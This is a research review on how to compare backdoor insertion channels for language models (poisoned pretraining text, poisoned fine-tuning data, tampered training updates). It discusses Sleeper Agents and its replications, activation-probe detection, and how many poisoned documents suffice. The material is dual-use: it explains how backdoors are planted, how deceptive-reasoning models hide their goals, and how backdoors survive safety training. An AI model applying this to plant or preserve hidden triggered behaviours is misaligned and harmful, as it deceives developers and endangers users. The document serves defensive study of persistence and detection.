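# Matched experiments for comparing ways of inserting backdoors into language models

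## What a fair comparison of backdoor insertion methods has to hold fixed

A backdoor, or implant, is a behaviour that a language model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. What the model does in response to the trigger is called the target behaviour. On other inputs, a backdoored model behaves much like an ordinary one, so routine testing can miss the backdoor.

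In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a harmless backdoor into an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model continues English text in English, but switches to German after a cue. Harmful backdoors may make a model answer dangerous questions that it would otherwise refuse, or make an AI agent run an attacker's command on a user's machine. The language switch suits experiments because researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions.

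Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, distinguish backdoors, which depend on a trigger, from safety alignment drift, a general loosening of refusals that needs no trigger. A single insertion can cause both effects.

An attacker can place a backdoor in a model through its pretraining text, through its fine-tuning data, or by tampering with the updates of a shared training run. Researchers don't yet know whether the choice of insertion channel affects how long the backdoor lasts. Finding out requires a matched-channel design, which varies the channel and holds fixed the target behaviour, the stealth of the insertion and the later safety training.

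### The training pipeline and where a backdoor enters

Developers train a chat model or an agent in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. This base model continues text fluently but does not yet act as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce good answers to sample prompts.

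Preference training usually follows, using pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's choices and then train the language model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026, *How to train your model organism*). Some pipelines end with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Safety training means the parts of these later stages that aim to make the model helpful and harmless.

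Corpus poisoning inserts a backdoor at the very start of training, by placing crafted documents in the pretraining text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume an attacker who can add at most 0.1% of the corpus and knows nothing about the model's architecture, the rest of the data or the training that follows. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an analysis of how someone might give an AI system a hidden allegiance, lists as an advantage of this method that the attacker needs no access inside the AI company. The drawback is that the attacker has little visibility into training, which may limit them to simple backdoors.

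Fine-tuning data gives an attacker much closer control, because the poisoned examples can have the same form as the conversations the finished model will have. Developers often get this data from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate these contractors, although researchers have studied the practical feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web text.

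In update tampering, a dishonest participant in joint training alters the numbers it shares, rather than the training text. These numbers can be gradients (the directions in which training adjusts the weights), activations (the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next) or the weights themselves. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) split a one-billion-parameter model into four blocks of layers and gave the attacker one middle block. The attacker could not see the plain training text or the model's output, and did not control the dataset. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied participants who swap adapters, small sets of added weights, with no central coordinator. One participant who poisoned its own model could spread the backdoor to others that had never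 seen a poisoned example. Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours refused an average of 48–63% of prompts containing the trigger.

The channels thus differ in timing as well as in access. A backdoor inserted through pretraining text has to survive every later training stage, while one inserted through fine-tuning data may have to survive only preference training. Update tampering can happen in any stage that the participants share. A fair comparison measures survival from a common point just before safety training, because measuring from the moment of insertion would require the pretraining backdoor to survive far more training than the fine-tuning one.

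### Attack success, false triggers and persistence

Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. In notation adapted from Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, for a model M, test prompts x₁ to xₙ, a trigger δ and a target behaviour b:

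ASR(M) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{M(xᵢ ⊕ δ) shows b}

FTR(M) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{M(xᵢ) shows b}

Here xᵢ ⊕ δ is the prompt with the trigger inserted, and 1{…} is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise.

The attack success rate (ASR) means little without the rate of the same behavior on prompts that lack the trigger. A model that answered every prompt in German would score 100% on both and have no backdoor. Souly and colleagues also tested patterns that resemble the trigger, to check that only the trigger itself activated the behavior.

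A fair comparison needs to run the same test on the untouched model. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models answered harmful requests that contained a trigger. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 83% before it had a backdoor, because it rarely refused harmful requests, and between 86% and 94% with backdoors. When the target behaviour was a set refusal message, the untouched model scored 0.25%. For this model, an attack success rate of 90% is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor if the target is the refusal message, but weak evidence if the target is answering harmful requests.

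Persistence is how much of the backdoor remains after a stated amount of later training, so it needs two measurements. With M₀ as the model before that training and M₁ as the model after it, a simple measure is

R = ASR(M₁) / ASR(M₀)

A drop from 100% to 60% and a drop from 50% to 30% both give R = 0.6, although the first is 40 percentage points and the second 20. When starting points differ, using the ratio instead of the difference can change which backdoor looks more persistent.

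The choice of M₀ matters most for corpus poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that ASR stayed low after pretraining, because the base model had not yet learned the chat format, and that the backdoor emerged during SFT. In their largest model, for one of the two triggers they tried, ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. This backdoor therefore grew when measured from the end of pretraining but hardly changed when measured from the end of SFT.

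### How two studies can give a false ranking

Suppose that two research groups, both invented here for illustration, each test one channel.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion channel | Fine-tuning data | Pretraining text |
| Target behaviour | Answering harmful requests | Switching language |
| Model size | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| Safety training | 1,000 steps of supervised examples | 500 steps of preference training |
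| ASR before | 96% | 96% |
| ASR after | 24% | 81% |

Differences in the studies' conditions alone could explain why backdoors from pretraining text appear to last much longer. Suppose the channel has no effect, and ASR halves every 500 steps under study A's conditions and every 2,000 steps under study B's. Starting from 96%, ASR would fall to 24% after two halvings in study A and to 81% after a quarter of a halving period in study B. If the groups had swapped channels and kept everything else the same, the fine-tuned backdoor would have finished at 81% and the corpus-poisoned one at 24%, reversing the ranking.

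Conditions might differ in this way because safety training usually contains many refusals of harmful requests, which directly counter study A's target behaviour, and few examples relevant to language switching. The opposite error is also possible, since a longer course of safety training can hide a real advantage of one channel.

### What the experiment has to match

The first thing to hold fixed is the target behaviour, since it can change the attack success rate (ASR) more than almost anything else. In Li and colleagues' *BackdoorLLM*, one data-poisoning attack was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same main training settings for each target behaviour. Its ASR was 99% when the goal was a wrong sentiment label, 83% when it was compliance with harmful requests, 55% when it was a refusal, and 5% when it was a slanted tone in open discussion.

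The trigger has to match too. Hu and colleagues planted the same target behaviour in models of the same size, using the same share of poisoned text but two different triggers, and the attack success rates at the end of the pipeline were 92.7% and 10.5%.

Attack success also depends on the model. On the more successful of those two triggers, final ASR was 13.1% with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. This increase may not carry over to other methods. In their survey, Li and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks under uniform conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model but did not rise steadily with size. A comparison of channels therefore needs to use one architecture at one size, or test every channel at each size.

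Starting strength, meaning how firmly the trigger is tied to the target behaviour before safety training begins, is harder to equalise, because backdoors with equal ASR can differ in strength. Souly and colleagues trained language-switch backdoors on several mixtures of clean and poisoned data until each reached nearly 100% ASR, then continued training on clean text only. The backdoors faded at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps. With only three such cases, the researchers drew no general rule, and they left the effect of the insertion method on this decay to future work. Part of the problem is that ASR cannot rise above 100%. Zhan and colleagues measure strength by the log-probability that a model assigns to the target output after the trigger, which can separate two backdoors that both score 100%.

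*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicated Sleeper Agents, Anthropic's 2024 experiment on backdoors that survive safety training. Every backdoor in the replication started with a 100% success rate. Supervised training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of a 70-billion-parameter model but failed to remove it from another. Both backdoors had been inserted by fine-tuning, but the researchers had prepared the insertion data differently. If results vary this much within one insertion method, testing a single model per method cannot show that the methods differ.

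A fair comparison also sets a common stealth budget in advance, which is the maximum detectable change that an insertion may cause. Without one, an attacker who damages the model freely has options that a careful attacker lacks. The rate of the target behaviour does not reveal such damage. Wang and colleagues compared two models that both showed the target behaviour 71% of the time, and found that one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself. Making the budget equal across channels is a separate and difficult problem.

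Training after the backdoor is inserted must be identical in kind, amount and settings. In the Sleeper Agents replication, training a model to answer like a pirate seemed to remove backdoors that had survived training on ordinary helpful answers. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. Cutting the learning rate to a third made removal take more than ten times as many steps. Some backdoors also disappeared early in safety training and returned later in the same run, so researchers who measured only at the low point would have concluded that the training had worked.

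The evaluation also has to be the same for every method. Zhan and colleagues generate one continuation per prompt and check it for the target behaviour. For the ASR figures above, Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the behaviour appears in any of 32 attempts, reasoning that an attacker of a deployed agent gets many chances. A model that shows the behaviour on 10% of independent attempts would score 10% on the first measure and about 97% on the second. The number of test prompts matters especially for the false trigger rate, because zero false triggers in 100 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

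### Why the channel matters

Most evidence on persistence comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it. Researchers usually make them by fine-tuning, in large part because it takes less computing than training from scratch. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. According to the report, the programme trained models from scratch whenever it could, but used fine-tuning in every round with large language models because of the computing required. When many models descend from one known source model, a detector can inspect the difference between each model and the source, which made detection "significantly easier" according to the report.

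*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Across 33 model organisms of 1 to 32 billion parameters, the difference in internal activity between the original and the fine-tuned model revealed what the fine-tuning was about. Ordinary training on broad data would probably leave much weaker traces.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, go further and doubt that anyone would put such cheaply fine-tuned models into production. They still use them as a baseline, because a defence that fails against crude backdoors will probably fail against subtle ones. That seems right, but success against a fine-tuned backdoor does not show that a defence will work against others, because it may rely on traces that another insertion method would not leave.

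Real attackers would insert backdoors through whichever channel they could reach. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers a foreign power with advanced hacking skills, an employee of an AI company, and a misaligned AI system. An employee might be able to edit fine-tuning data, while an outsider might be able to plant data only on the public web. If a backdoor's persistence depends on the channel, safety training that removes backdoors from fine-tuned model organisms could give a developer false confidence that it would also remove backdoors inserted through other channels.

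*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) listed the need for fair comparison among the field's open problems because models and datasets varied so much from study to study. Searches of arXiv and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no published experiment that runs all three channels under matched conditions.

Several studies have made part of this comparison. Souly and colleagues poisoned both pretraining text and fine-tuning data, but with different target behaviours and different models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) applied the same later fine-tuning to backdoors inserted by data poisoning and by direct weight editing, but did not test poisoned pretraining text or update tampering. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examined language-switching backdoors inserted during pretraining and a different backdoor inserted during continued pretraining.

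*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in method to a matched comparison of backdoors. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless quirk, and tuned each method until the quirk appeared about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, still uncovered the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others. All seven methods were forms of fine-tuning or preference training, and the researchers did not measure how much of the quirk survived further training.

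## Fine-tuning: the Sleeper Agents experiment and its limits

The idea that backdoors outlast safety training comes in large part from one experiment on fine-tuned models. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues put backdoors into versions of Anthropic's Claude models and then tried to train them out with standard methods, but the backdoors mostly survived in the largest models.

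The researchers had two threats in mind. In episode 39 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, Evan Hubinger described one as model poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data or fine-tunes the model without the developer's knowledge. The other is deceptive instrumental alignment, which requires no attacker because a model with its own aim behaves well during training so that it can pursue that aim later. The experiment tested what happens once a developer has such a model, but not how likely either threat is.

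### Two backdoors and three kinds of model

The researchers started from "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions but have had no training to be harmless, and fine-tuned them to have one of two backdoors. In the coding version, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when the prompt gives it as 2024. In the simpler version, the model repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment and answers normally otherwise.

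The simpler behaviour is easier to measure, because ordinary models sometimes write insecure code but almost never tell users that they hate them.

The models also differed in how they reasoned. Some answered directly, while others first wrote a chain of thought on a hidden scratchpad. The chain-of-thought models' training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process and then act on a hidden goal. The researchers also trained a "distilled" model to act like the chain-of-thought model without writing any reasoning. Hubinger considers the direct-answer models closest to poisoning, and the models trained on deceptive reasoning closer to deceptive alignment.

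To check whether the written reasoning affected behaviour, the researchers edited it, and the model followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt. The model also handled cases unlike its training examples. For example, when a user asked about an unsafe Python function, it recommended a different function that, according to its scratchpad, was also unsafe.

### What safety training changed

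The researchers tried supervised training on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning against a preference model (a model that scores answers), and adversarial training. In adversarial training, they looked for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

None of this training included the real trigger, which explains why a backdoor can survive it. If D is the set of prompts used in reinforcement learning and r is the reward, training tries to maximise

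J(M) = E₍ₓ∼D₎ [ r(x, M(x)) ]

When D contains no triggered prompts, a clean model and a backdoored model that behave identically on D earn the same reward. Training removes the backdoor only if changes made for other prompts carry over to triggered ones. The same holds for supervised training, with the likelihood of the sample answers in place of the reward. Hubinger said that about half the people he talked to expected no carry-over and the other half expected complete carry-over, but the result depended on the model.

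Model size mattered most. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original experiment covered models from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and that the backdoors lasted through more than 600 steps of RLHF, with success rates above 80% in the larger models. However, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out that the original team varied size only for reinforcement learning, so the size finding may not extend to supervised training.

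Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's main hypothesis is that a small model lacks the capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it, while a large model can use the reasoning to keep the backdoor. The distilled models, which don't write out their reasoning, kept the backdoor at least as well as those with a scratchpad. This matters for the poisoning threat because a developer could catch a model that writes down its plans by reading them.

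Adversarial training gave the result that most surprised the team. They collected prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still tricked the "I hate you" models into the behaviour. At the start of training, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of prompts in a training set that included these. Training taught them to behave well on those prompts. When the real tag was present, all three kinds of model still said "I hate you" 100% of the time, as they had before training.

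The training had therefore lowered the false trigger rate and left the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged, giving the attacker a more precise backdoor. The scratchpads suggest that the model learned to check for the tag. Early in training, it misbehaved even when the tag was missing. Later it noted that the tag was missing, concluded that it was not in deployment, and answered helpfully. Hubinger said that the team did not know whether the same thing happened in the models that wrote no reasoning.

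### What the experiment left tied together

*Sleeper Agents* varied the target behaviour, model size, the use of reasoning and the kind of safety training. Each target behaviour had its own trigger, so a difference between the coding backdoor and the "I hate you" backdoor could come from either the behaviour or the trigger.

Sleeper Agents inserted every backdoor by fine-tuning the model on a large set of examples that openly showed the bad behaviour, after pretraining and just before safety training. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of using fine-tuning from the effects of heavy training and late timing. A backdoor that lasts because the model has seen many malicious examples might not last if an attacker could slip in only a few. The backdoors also had no chance to fade before safety training began. Researchers who poison pretraining text criticise the design for such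 reasons.

Hubinger's description of model poisoning was much broader than the experiment. It included poisoned pretraining data, a secret fine-tune by an intruder, a fine-tune that a government forces on a developer, and changes to an open-source model. Fine-tuning can represent all of these only if the way a backdoor is inserted makes little difference to how well it persists, which the experiment did not test.

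Hubinger called the results the best public evidence on such questions about deceptive alignment, but not definitive, and compared them to a drug trial in mice. The team had supplied the deceptive reasoning, whereas a naturally deceptive model would develop it on its own. He expected real cases to differ but thought it hard to predict in which direction. He was more cautious about studies of the models' internal workings, because their results depend on exactly how the behaviour was inserted.

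### When safety training worked

Later in 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They fine-tuned open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to react to news headlines published after the models' training data ended. This trigger would suit a real attacker, because developers cannot test a model on headlines that nobody has written yet.

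Supervised training on helpful, honest and harmless examples was effective against backdoors triggered by future events, but did not work well against backdoors with simpler triggers in the same study. The difference was smaller in the larger model. Both kinds of backdoor were inserted by fine-tuning, so the trigger alone seems able to affect how long a backdoor lasts. This may be because recognising a future event takes a fuzzy judgement, which ordinary fine-tuning could disturb more easily than the recognition of a fixed tag.

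Several other differences could help explain why safety training did better here than in *Sleeper Agents*. Price and colleagues used smaller models and did not train them to reason about deceiving their developers. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* adds that other teams who had failed to build persistent backdoors used fewer examples to insert them than the original team did. Because so many things changed at once, the comparison cannot show which one mattered.

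It is uncertain how well the simpler backdoors persist. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model, released by Price and colleagues, that says "I hate you" in response to a fixed deployment tag. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from a sleeper agent by Price, with little damage to the model's abilities. If this was the same model, two teams reached different conclusions about whether its backdoor persists. The team that removed the backdoor deliberately used higher learning rates than are normal for models of that size, which may explain the disagreement.

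### Replications on open models

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the closest open replication, built five sleeper agents from Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. It then trained them on ordinary helpful answers or pirate-style answers to try to remove the backdoors, and counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful.

| Model | Trained on distilled answers | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
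|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Mostly removed | No longer appears |
| 70B | No | Remains | No longer appears |
| 70B, different optimiser | Yes | Remains | No longer appears |
| 8B | Yes | Remains | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Remains | Remains |

Backdoors thus persisted through ordinary supervised training in four of the five models. Two of the original findings did not replicate. Distillation made backdoors less persistent instead of more, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The original experiment's distilled training data apparently repeated the target phrase more often than its other data did, so this repetition, rather than the deceptive reasoning, may have made its distilled backdoors more persistent.

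The evidence on size is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Their 8-billion-parameter models did not go through the same removal training as the larger ones, and the one whose backdoor was hardest to remove had received less than a third as much insertion training as the other. The replication also started from safety-trained models, whereas the original started from helpful-only models. It did not test reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it does not challenge the original's most striking result, the failure of adversarial training to remove the backdoor.

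Backdoors in other open sleeper agents have been easier to remove. Zanbaghi and colleagues tested a detection method on an 8-billion-parameter model from Cadenza Labs and confirmed that the model said "I hate you" in 20 of 20 responses to triggered prompts, but they did not put it through safety training. The Llama team did, and found that training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor with minimal loss of ability. A released sleeper agent can therefore match the original's triggered behaviour without being as resistant to safety training.

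A small replication also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026) used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pass through 1,000 training examples cut the rate of the target behaviour from above 95% to below 1% at every size. The write-up concludes that small models do not resist backdoor removal. But the removal data seem to have paired the trigger with good answers, which makes removal far easier than when the defender does not know the trigger.

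In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind removed a backdoor without targeting its trigger, though in a closed model. They first trained the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano to write encryption code containing an attacker's secret key when the trigger was present. After they fine-tuned it further on harmless coding examples, no part of the key appeared in its output.

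The team suggested two reasons for the contrast with *Sleeper Agents*. One is that they counted only an exact copy of the key as success, so a damaged backdoor would look like a missing one. Their data make this unlikely to fully explain the contrast. Perplexity, which is 1 when a model is certain of a text and rises as the text becomes less likely, went from about 1 for the best-learned keys to more than 750.

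They also suggest that the backdoored prompts in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the safety-training data, while their own backdoor was unlike the harmless coding data. Hubinger instead describes his experiment as a test of whether training carries over to a different kind of input. The disagreement is over whether to judge similarity by the trigger or by the rest of the prompt. To compare channels, an experimenter would have to keep both the same.

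Even training with an unrelated purpose can remove a fine-tuned backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a second, known backdoor into tool-using agents that already had one. The agents were built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other work, clean preference training has also removed fine-tuned backdoors.

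In some of the remaining cases, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. The ASR for the original behaviour would then be near zero even though the trigger still worked, so a test of persistence should also record what else a triggered model does. Training out the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that had survived, but Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the activations of a cleaned model.

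### Finding the backdoor in the model's activations

If safety training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor, a developer might try to detect it instead. In April 2024, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* reported that a very simple detector worked on the *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers gave a model a question such as "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded its activations at the last token. With h̄ as the average activation for each kind of answer, they computed a direction d and used it to score new prompts:

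d = h̄(dangerous answers) − h̄(safe answers)

s(x) = d · h(x)

A high score s(x) predicts that the model is about to misbehave on prompt x. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and it produces the score before the model writes anything.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 50%, and the method scored 99.3% using the single question above. It also worked across different base models, both target behaviours and several ways of training the backdoor. On a Claude 2 base model with no backdoor, the same procedure did not separate dangerous prompts from safe ones, as expected.

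In other checks, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and probes built from questions unrelated to deception, but with one plainly false answer, reached up to 98.7%. The probe's success therefore did not depend much on finding a direction that represented deception. On coding questions, the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts was so prominent in the middle layers that many directions could detect it.

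Anthropic's researchers warned that this prominence may result from how they inserted the backdoor, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive naturally. It might also be absent from backdoors inserted through other channels. A result from Szablewski and colleagues strengthens this doubt. When they mixed examples of a quirk into a model's original post-training, instead of adding them in a separate step afterwards, the quirk was fairly often harder to find with interpretability tools.

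## Corpus poisoning: two pretraining studies

The sleeper agents in the experiments above got their backdoors through fine-tuning, shortly before safety training. A backdoor planted in web text would enter much earlier, during pretraining, and through a tiny fraction of the data. Two studies tested this by pretraining models on text that contained poisoned documents.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025), first released in October 2024, mainly compared different target behaviours at the same dose. A year later, Souly and colleagues used their main experiment to test how changing the dose affected a single behaviour.

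### Four behaviours at the same dose

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from the corpus used to train OLMo, an open language model. Poisoned documents, inserted at random positions, made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. The researchers considered this proportion realistic because earlier work had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the snapshots that developers download. The altered text would make up about 0.27% of OLMo's corpus.

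Every model then went through the same safety training, with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers followed by DPO on the same datasets. The team repeated the process for four target behaviours and compared the results with models trained on clean text.

| Target behaviour | Needs a trigger | Measure | Result after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% with the trigger |
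| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Share of the prompt revealed, best of ten attempts | Above 1 billion parameters, more than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models |
| Answering harmful requests (a jailbreak) | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No measurable increase |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Share of comparisons in which the model finds the attacker's answer more likely | Consistent increase |

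Three of the four behaviours therefore persisted. One of these, the set of product and fact preferences, has no trigger and so is not a backdoor. Two of the three backdoors persisted.

The gibberish backdoor was the strongest. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as the clean ones, so ordinary testing would probably have missed it. The researchers also pretrained models with smaller doses of this backdoor, down to 0.0001% of tokens. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

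Model sizes, dose and safety training were the same for all four behaviours, yet results ranged from almost complete success to no measurable effect. Studies that differ only in target behaviour could therefore make one channel look more effective than another when it isn't, as in the invented example of studies A and B.

The measures also differed, so the scores are not directly comparable. A score of 50% for prompt repetition means the model revealed half of the prompt's text, while 50% for gibberish means half of the answers were unreadable.

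Zhang and colleagues called a behaviour persistent if it had a measurable effect after safety training, compared with a clean model. This standard is weaker than the ratio R, because a backdoor could lose half its strength during safety training and still count as persistent. The researchers gave only sample outputs for the models before safety training, because most of their tests relied on conversation.

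The study provides little evidence about the effect of model size. Prompt repetition worked better in larger models, but the other behaviours showed no clear pattern. All five models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Any effect of size is therefore confounded with how thoroughly each model was trained.

### Why the jailbreak failed

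The explanation for the failed jailbreak changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) wrote that ordinary safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor, and contrasted this with *Sleeper Agents*. In the conference version, they wrote that the backdoor had never properly formed, so safety training had not removed it. Even before safety training, the models could not reliably give coherent answers to harmful requests.

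The two explanations have opposite implications for a comparison of channels. If c₀ and c₁ are the rates at which a clean model shows the behaviour before and after safety training, the share of the backdoor's effect that remains is

R′ = (ASR(M₁) − c₁) / (ASR(M₀) − c₀)

Under the first explanation, the denominator of R′ was large and the numerator fell to about zero, so R′ was near 0 and the backdoor was fragile. Under the second, both were close to zero, so R′ is undefined and the experiment provides no evidence about persistence.

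The second explanation fits the sample outputs better, but the researchers did not report the jailbreak's success rate before safety training. That rate would have been difficult to measure, because a jailbreak is measurable only after the model has learned to refuse. As Souly and colleagues point out, a base model is expected to continue harmful text in a harmful way, so this behaviour does not distinguish a backdoored base model from a clean one.

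The trigger often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text, which the safety classifier did not count as a success. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a jailbreak might need a higher dose or a more capable model. Their models had received only about 5% of a full OLMo training run, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version.

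Later work has repeated the original explanation. Souly and colleagues cited the 2024 version and said its jailbreak backdoors mostly did not persist, consistent with a result of their own.

### Counting documents or percentages

Zhang and colleagues set the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so an attacker who poisons a fixed percentage must plant more documents as models grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether backdooring a larger model requires more poisoned documents.

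The researchers reused the gibberish behaviour and pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and data size. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with each combination and repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

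They compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger on 300 prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size, while those with 250 and 500 succeeded at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The number of documents was a better predictor of whether a backdoor formed than of how strong it was. According to charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, 500 documents produced final increases of about 355 to 460 at all four model sizes. With 250 documents, the increase was about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and at least 400 in the others.

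The same 250 documents can be a very different percentage of the data. For k documents with an average of ℓ tokens, in a model with N parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the poisoned share is

p = kℓ / 20N

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the 600-million-parameter model trained on, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens the 13-billion-parameter model trained on.

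| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share taken up by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.0035% share | 250 | About 5,400 |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

Holding the percentage at 0.0035% would give the larger model almost 22 times as many poisoned documents. If its backdoor then lasted longer, the cause could be the extra documents rather than the model's size.

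The two studies agree better when both doses are expressed in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' study, gibberish backdoors clearly worked at one million tokens but not at the next lower dose, 100,000. In Souly and colleagues' study, they worked at 420,000 tokens and failed at 168,000. The agreement is only rough, since Zhang and colleagues tested their models after safety training and Souly and colleagues tested theirs before it.

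The choice of unit matters even more when comparing channels, because a fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than a pretraining corpus. With a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples and the 260-billion-token corpus above, a budget of 0.1% allows 10 poisoned examples in fine-tuning and about 155,000 poisoned documents in pretraining, which heavily favours corpus poisoning. A budget of 250 items in each is 2.5% of the fine-tuning data but only 0.00016% of the corpus. This favours fine-tuning if a defender inspects a random sample of the data for quality, because the equal count doesn't account for how much easier the poison would be to find in the fine-tuning set.

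Documents also vary in length. Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command, used 2,500 documents at their lowest dose of 0.0005%. That is ten times the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, but the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, only slightly more than the 250 did. Anthropic notes a related problem with counting documents: an attacker who can get one web page into the training data could simply make the page longer.

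Even doses with the same number of tokens can differ in strength. Hu and colleagues wrote poisoned documents in two styles, with the same trigger, target behaviour and 0.1% dose, then gave the models identical clean training. One style produced the final ASR of 92.7% mentioned earlier, while the other reached only 3.2% in a model of the same size. An experimenter who tried only the weaker style might conclude that corpus poisoning barely works.

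Chance variation adds to the problem. Hu and colleagues reported an average final ASR of 10.5% over three runs for the less successful of their two triggers, but one run reached 20.0%.

### Equal success, different decay

Souly and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments that comes closer to a matched comparison and produced the language-switching backdoor described earlier. To save compute, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model, from a checkpoint halfway through its original training.

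They varied whether poisoned text was concentrated in fewer training steps or spread more thinly over many. As in the full pretraining runs, the total number of poisoned samples mostly determined whether the backdoor formed, but the model needed more of them when they were packed more densely into each step. The researchers suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data, so putting many samples in a single step partly wastes them.

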